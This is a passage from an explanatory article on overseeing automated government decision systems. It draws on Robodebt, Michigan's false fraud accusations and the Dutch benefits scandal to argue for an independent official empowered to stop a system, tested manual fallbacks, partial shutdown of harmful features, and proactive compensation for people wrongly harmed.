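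As in a pilot, a named person independent of the project needs the power to act on the triggers. That person also shouldn't be responsible for the project's budget. The government expected the package that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly from the scheme itself, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026). Stopping the scheme would have created a budget shortfall.

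The named person also needs direct access to the decisions, logs and legal advice, so that they don't have to rely on what officials provide, as the misled ombudsman did. If that person decides to keep using the system after a trigger, they should publish the reasons within a fixed time. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that Australia consider a body with the power to monitor and audit automated decisions across government. A single department would find such a body harder to ignore, but it would probably act more slowly than someone inside the agency.

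### A working fallback

The ability to switch off an AI system is useful only if the service can continue without it. New York could replace its chatbot with a link to the city's website, yet took nearly two years to do so. A benefit office needs trained officials, paper or electronic forms that work without the score, and a way to decide which claims come first.

The agency can test its fallback by having a few offices switch off the score for a day each quarter. If the whole service receives 400 claims a day and can decide only 300 without the score, the backlog grows by 2,000 in 20 working days. Managers could borrow staff, or pay low-risk claims provisionally and check them later. They should also decide who is responsible for finding the claimants who can't wait.

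Sometimes an agency can turn off the dangerous part of a system and keep the rest. A claims system can still store files and make payments after officials turn off its automatic fraud accusations. This option is important when replacing the whole system takes years. Michigan was still working towards a new system in 2024, nearly a decade after the false accusations.

### Redress for the people harmed

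The agency should look for everyone affected by an error, not only those who complained or appealed. It can do this only if it has recorded which version of the system contributed to each decision. It should stop collecting disputed debts at once, as the Royal Commission recommended for debts under review, and restore payments without asking each person to prove the error again.

Compensation for other losses can take much longer than repayment. In Michigan, a judge approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people in January 2024, almost nine years after the lawsuit began. Some people whom the state had wrongly accused were not eligible (Michigan Public, 2022). The Dutch government offered recognised victims at least €30,000 each, but many waited years for officials to assess their full losses.

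Australia cancelled or refunded the unlawful debts, paid A$112 million after the 2021 settlement and agreed in 2025 to pay up to A$475 million more in compensation. SBS puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, which appears to include the cancelled debts. The new settlement lets most eligible people choose between a fixed payment and an individual assessment. People who had money taken from them can get A$1,750 without proving any loss, while those with larger losses can submit evidence and wait for an assessment. The settlement also covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after the death of someone close to them, if a Robodebt contributed to that death.

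The two routes are a sensible design, but they came very late. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* says that fixed payments should arrive between October 2026 and March 2027 and individual payments should start in mid-2028, more than eight years after the scheme ended. An agency could agree on similar compensation arrangements before launch, with a modest automatic payment for anyone wrongly cut off and a reserve to fund it.
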